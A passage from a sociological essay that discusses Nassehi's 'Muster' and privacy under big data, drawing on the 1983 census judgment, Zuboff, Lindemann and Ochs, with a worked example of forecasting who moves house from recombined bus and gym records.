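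The forecast also depends on data about other people. If one of the 60 has her records deleted, the analyst still has records of 59 people, of whom 44 or 45 moved, and the rate stays at about 75 per cent. Anyone who learns the same two facts about her from a neighbour can still apply that rate to her. Rolf adds that companies can harm people's interests by combining even data that do not identify anyone, such as anonymised health or movement records, for purposes nobody originally intended.

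In *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?*, an essay for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Nassehi (2014) called data traces practically unavoidable for anyone unwilling to give up ordinary cultural techniques. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in November 2019, a few months after *Muster* appeared. According to Rolf's summary, the judges considered it almost impossible for people to keep their personal data from companies unless they forgo services that are now part of everyday life.

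### The census judgment of 1983

The same court had established informational self-determination as a right in its census judgment of 15 December 1983. Roßnagel and Friedewald (2022), in *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung*, quote the judges' warning that whoever runs an integrated information system can join a person's data with other collections into a partly or largely complete picture of the personality, and that the person cannot adequately check whether the picture is accurate or how others use it. The judges thought that people who cannot tell what others know about them may no longer feel free to plan and decide for themselves. They also saw a danger to democracy, which depends on citizens who are able to act and take part.

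The court was therefore worried about recombination 36 years before Nassehi's book. But it also held that people do not have unlimited control over "their" data, because a personality develops within a community and depends on communication. As Roßnagel and Friedewald explain, authorities may process personal data for the common good if they follow rules and keep the processing proportionate.

The judgment is less helpful with groups. The judges had in mind a file assembled from one person's records, whereas the forecast for the 60 comes from comparing many people. Roßnagel and Friedewald observe that AI and big data increasingly affect third parties and whole groups, and they ask how far individuals can still exercise the right in practice. That question is close to what Nassehi's word "improbability" suggests, but they conclude that the right needs support from other protective measures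 and from collective responsibilities.

### A privacy that never existed

In his 2014 essay, written during the debate about surveillance by the NSA, an American intelligence agency, Nassehi suspected critics of big data of trying to save a form of privacy that had never existed. As in the book, he points to official statistics, which long predate the computer, and he calls even such early figures big data. When the German Empire founded its statistical office in 1872, it kept the figures secret because officials knew that data were the real means of steering society.

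In Nassehi's account, doctors, lawyers, teachers, social planners and the police brought data into private life by turning knowledge about populations into instructions for individuals. Their clients learned to look after their health, to want a career and to start a family. Nassehi also draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who described how people confess, giving an account of themselves to silent listeners who gain power by listening. A patient who tells a doctor how much he drinks may begin to see himself as a man with a habit to control. Nassehi thinks such observation helped create the image of the autonomous private person that critics now want to defend against it. He suggests calling the result "embedded privacy" and adds that people did not experience the outside pressure as direct coercion.

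The 2019 chapter appears to continue this argument under new labels. Its headings go from "Privacy 1.0" through "Privacy 1.0 as a result of big data?" to "Big data and privacy 2.0". Judging by the essay, privacy 1.0 is probably the private life that developed alongside official statistics and expert advice. Privacy 2.0 would then be private life today, when people constantly leave data traces and volunteer much of the information themselves, for example by logging their exercise or sharing their location. Nassehi notes in his introduction that the Western middle classes already tracked and disciplined themselves in the pre-digital world.

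The book repeats some of the essay almost unchanged. Rolf quotes a sentence from page 302 that Nassehi had used in 2014, about the net entering the private sphere, "where it has no business looking, though there is much to find". However, Nassehi seems to have become less dismissive of regulation. In the essay, he called criticism of big data superficial if it relied on protective rights against the state or anyone else, because modern states have always supplied themselves with data. In the book, Rolf finds pointers to where regulation could start (pp. 302 ff.).

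The last heading of the chapter is "Rescuing privacy?" In 2014, Nassehi answered that trying to rescue an unobservable, authentic and autonomous privacy would be rather naive. He wrote that big data endanger private life but also make it possible, much as experts' advice had done earlier, and that people may have to get used to the net as an extension of themselves. Rolf finds the book's tone pessimistic and reports Nassehi's view that big data destroy the dream of an internet that would make society more like a community again.

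Even if Nassehi's history is right, his conclusion may not follow. A private life that doctors and statisticians helped to shape may still be valuable to the people who lead it, and they can reasonably object when an internet provider intrudes on it. Nassehi has a good argument against anyone who hopes to return to an untouched private self, but it has little force against the judges of 1983, who never assumed that such a self existed.

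### Freedom through partial knowledge

Nassehi himself gives a reason to protect something like privacy when he argues that people are freer if others treat them only as partial carriers of information (pp. 92–93). A cashier needs to know whether a customer can pay, but not the customer's religion or state of health. Lindemann points out that the sociologist Georg Simmel described this in 1908. For Simmel, people nearly always involve only part of their person when they deal with one another, so each person is both inside and outside society. Nassehi, following Luhmann, places the whole person outside society.

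Lindemann's main objection is that digital technology threatens this freedom. She draws on the data protection researchers Martin Rost (2008) and Jörg Pohle (2012), who start from Luhmann's early book *Grundrechte als Institution* (Fundamental Rights as an Institution). Luhmann treats freedom and dignity there as a stopping rule that the political system sets for itself so that it cannot take over people's lives completely. Rost and Pohle apply the rule to knowledge. A bank should know an applicant's income, a clinic her illnesses and a political party her opinions, but no organisation should know all of these. They regard this separation as a condition of functional differentiation, since it helps to prevent a high position in the economy from bringing political power or victory in court.

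Large internet companies combine the information that separate organisations hold. Lindemann writes that one can draw conclusions about a person's health, politics, finances, family and taste in art from the data that Facebook or Google collect. She thinks Rost and Pohle's argument would have been ideal for Nassehi to test his own against. They agree with him that digital technology cuts across the function systems, but conclude that it undermines the division of society which, in his theory, explains the technology's success. Nassehi does not discuss their work, which Lindemann finds striking in a book that otherwise draws on such wide reading.

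As a claim about society, the objection goes further than the evidence. A company that knows a judge's debts and illnesses may be able to pressure her. If she gives in, the public will call it corruption, which shows that people still distinguish between law and money. Joined profiles make such abuses easier, but critics would need much more evidence to show that functional differentiation is breaking down.

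The objection succeeds as a claim about the individual. The freedom that Nassehi describes depends on the cashier's ignorance. Once a lender can infer an illness from someone's shopping, the applicant no longer brings only partial information to the lender's office. Nassehi was aware of such uses in 2014, when he wrote that recombined data allow conclusions about individual profiles and named creditworthiness and insurability as examples.

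Lindemann also disagrees with how Rost and Pohle bring in the human being, equal in freedom and dignity, as a limit on digital technology. She considers this idea a modern institution that people had to enforce long before computers. In the nineteenth century, very long working hours threatened to absorb the whole lives of wage earners, and the labour movement fought for shorter ones in the name of human rights. Nobody can predict whether such resistance will succeed, because it depends on historical circumstances and on how many people a movement can mobilise. If she is right, the limits on what one organisation may know about a person will also depend on political struggle.

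### Surveillance with and without a culprit

Zuboff traces surveillance to a business model, and Nassehi does not dispute her findings. In Rolf's account of her work, internet companies discovered a "behavioural surplus" in search, movement and speech data that everyone had ignored, and turned it into a product. If the bus company keeps a journey record after charging the fare and sells forecasts about the passenger, the record becomes surplus in Zuboff's sense. Users provide this data for free, and companies use it to predict and steer behaviour. Zuboff regards the resulting power as antidemocratic and likens it to a coup.

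Zuboff considers the use of such data a historical turning point. Nassehi stresses the continuity with statistical offices and professional advisers, and finds it ironic that people now report on themselves so readily. Zuboff can better explain why the bus company keeps its records, since it can make money from them, while Nassehi can better explain why anyone would pay, since forecasts sell only if passengers behave with some regularity. Rolf considers the two accounts compatible and wants social scientists to connect them. He thinks Zuboff pays too little attention to what medicine, science and public administration can learn from patterns, and that Nassehi lacks a developed critique of markets.

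The sociologist Cornelia Koppetsch reviewed *Muster* in 2019. According to Rolf, she accused Nassehi of a mechanistic picture of society, in which people, machines and algorithms produce social structures as if by themselves. She also said that he gave society's challenges hardly any role and ignored the consequences of digitalization. Rolf defends him against the last two charges. He replies that Nassehi considers questions about consequences legitimate and necessary, and keeps returning to them in almost hidden places, although he says they are not his subject (p. 295). Rolf suggests reading Nassehi as urging researchers who study the effects of technology to concentrate on protecting personal data.

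This defence does not answer the charge of mechanism. In the town, somebody at the bus company decided to release the records, and somebody at the internet provider decided to refuse 60 people a discount. A theory that explains technology by its fit with the structure of society can show why both companies had the opportunity, but it explains little about why these managers took it or who could have stopped them. Anyone who wants to regulate surveillance needs to know both.

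Near the start of *Soziologie der Privatheit*, another sociologist, Carsten Ochs (2022), dismisses as simplistic the thesis that digitalization is just "more of the same" modern society, and cites Nassehi as an example. Ochs accepts that much has continued, but he lists changes that he thinks established routines and norms have not kept up with, among them the opaque part that data analysis sometimes plays in elections and the trouble national courts have with global data companies. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Nassehi, who does see something new in the shift from the average person to the individual case.

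Ochs agrees with Nassehi that there is no timeless private sphere. He distinguishes forms of informational privacy by century. In the eighteenth century people managed their reputations, in the nineteenth they withdrew from social life, and in the twentieth they tried to control information about themselves. Each practice helped people cope with contradictions in the society of their time, and all three are still in use. Ochs sees another form emerging, which he calls privacy as a guarantee of blurriness (*Unschärfegarantie*). People have repeatedly found new ways to practise privacy, so this history is no reason to stop defending it.

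Ochs titles his closing chapter "Right to Unpredictability". Judging by the name, such a right would restrict forecasts rather than data collection. In the town, it might allow the internet provider to know the pattern but not to base anyone's contract terms on it. This would suit recombination better than consent does, because it would also protect people whose records were not used to find the pattern. But people welcome some forecasts, such as an early warning of an illness, so lawmakers would have to decide which uses to forbid.

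### Withholding and scrambling data

People can also try to protect themselves, as Lindemann does by withholding data from platforms. Philipps expects more users to encrypt their data or make it harder to read. He argues that the youngest generation is growing up aware of data misuse and with an expanding market for protective tools, but admits that habit has so far been stronger than such knowledge. He also reports Nassehi's explanation that users put up with the reuse of their data elsewhere because digital technology makes everyday life so much easier.

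Research on users provides only limited support for Philipps's expectation. Roßnagel and Friedewald summarize an analysis of seven empirical studies by Meier, Meinert and Krämer, who found that internet users are generally motivated to protect their privacy but take simple measures more often than complicated ones. People tend to protect themselves less if they believe that nothing they do will help.

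Simple measures such as paying in cash or encrypting data may not be enough to protect people against recombination. If one of the 60 had paid for the bus in cash, she would be missing from the bus company's list, but the gym would still have a record that she had left. About 46 of the 100 people who left the gym move house, assuming that those outside the group of 60 move at the same low rate as everyone else outside it. Her predicted chance of moving would therefore fall from 75 per cent to about 46 per cent, still far above the 8 per cent for the whole town. She would have to keep both records from the analyst to be as hard to predict as a stranger. Encryption would hide her journeys from outsiders, but not from the bus company if it has to read them to calculate her fare.

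A privacy tool could instead scramble the data. Suppose it replaces the bus records of half the adults, chosen at random, with invented ones, and one in five of the invented records shows a changed route. On average, the analyst then finds 40 people on both lists instead of 60. The forecast is still right for about two in three of them, but it identifies only 27 of the town's 80 movers, down from 45. Philipps expects such noise to restrict commercial, security and scientific uses. The internet provider would refuse fewer people its cheapest contract, but the council would find it harder to estimate how many flats were about to change hands.
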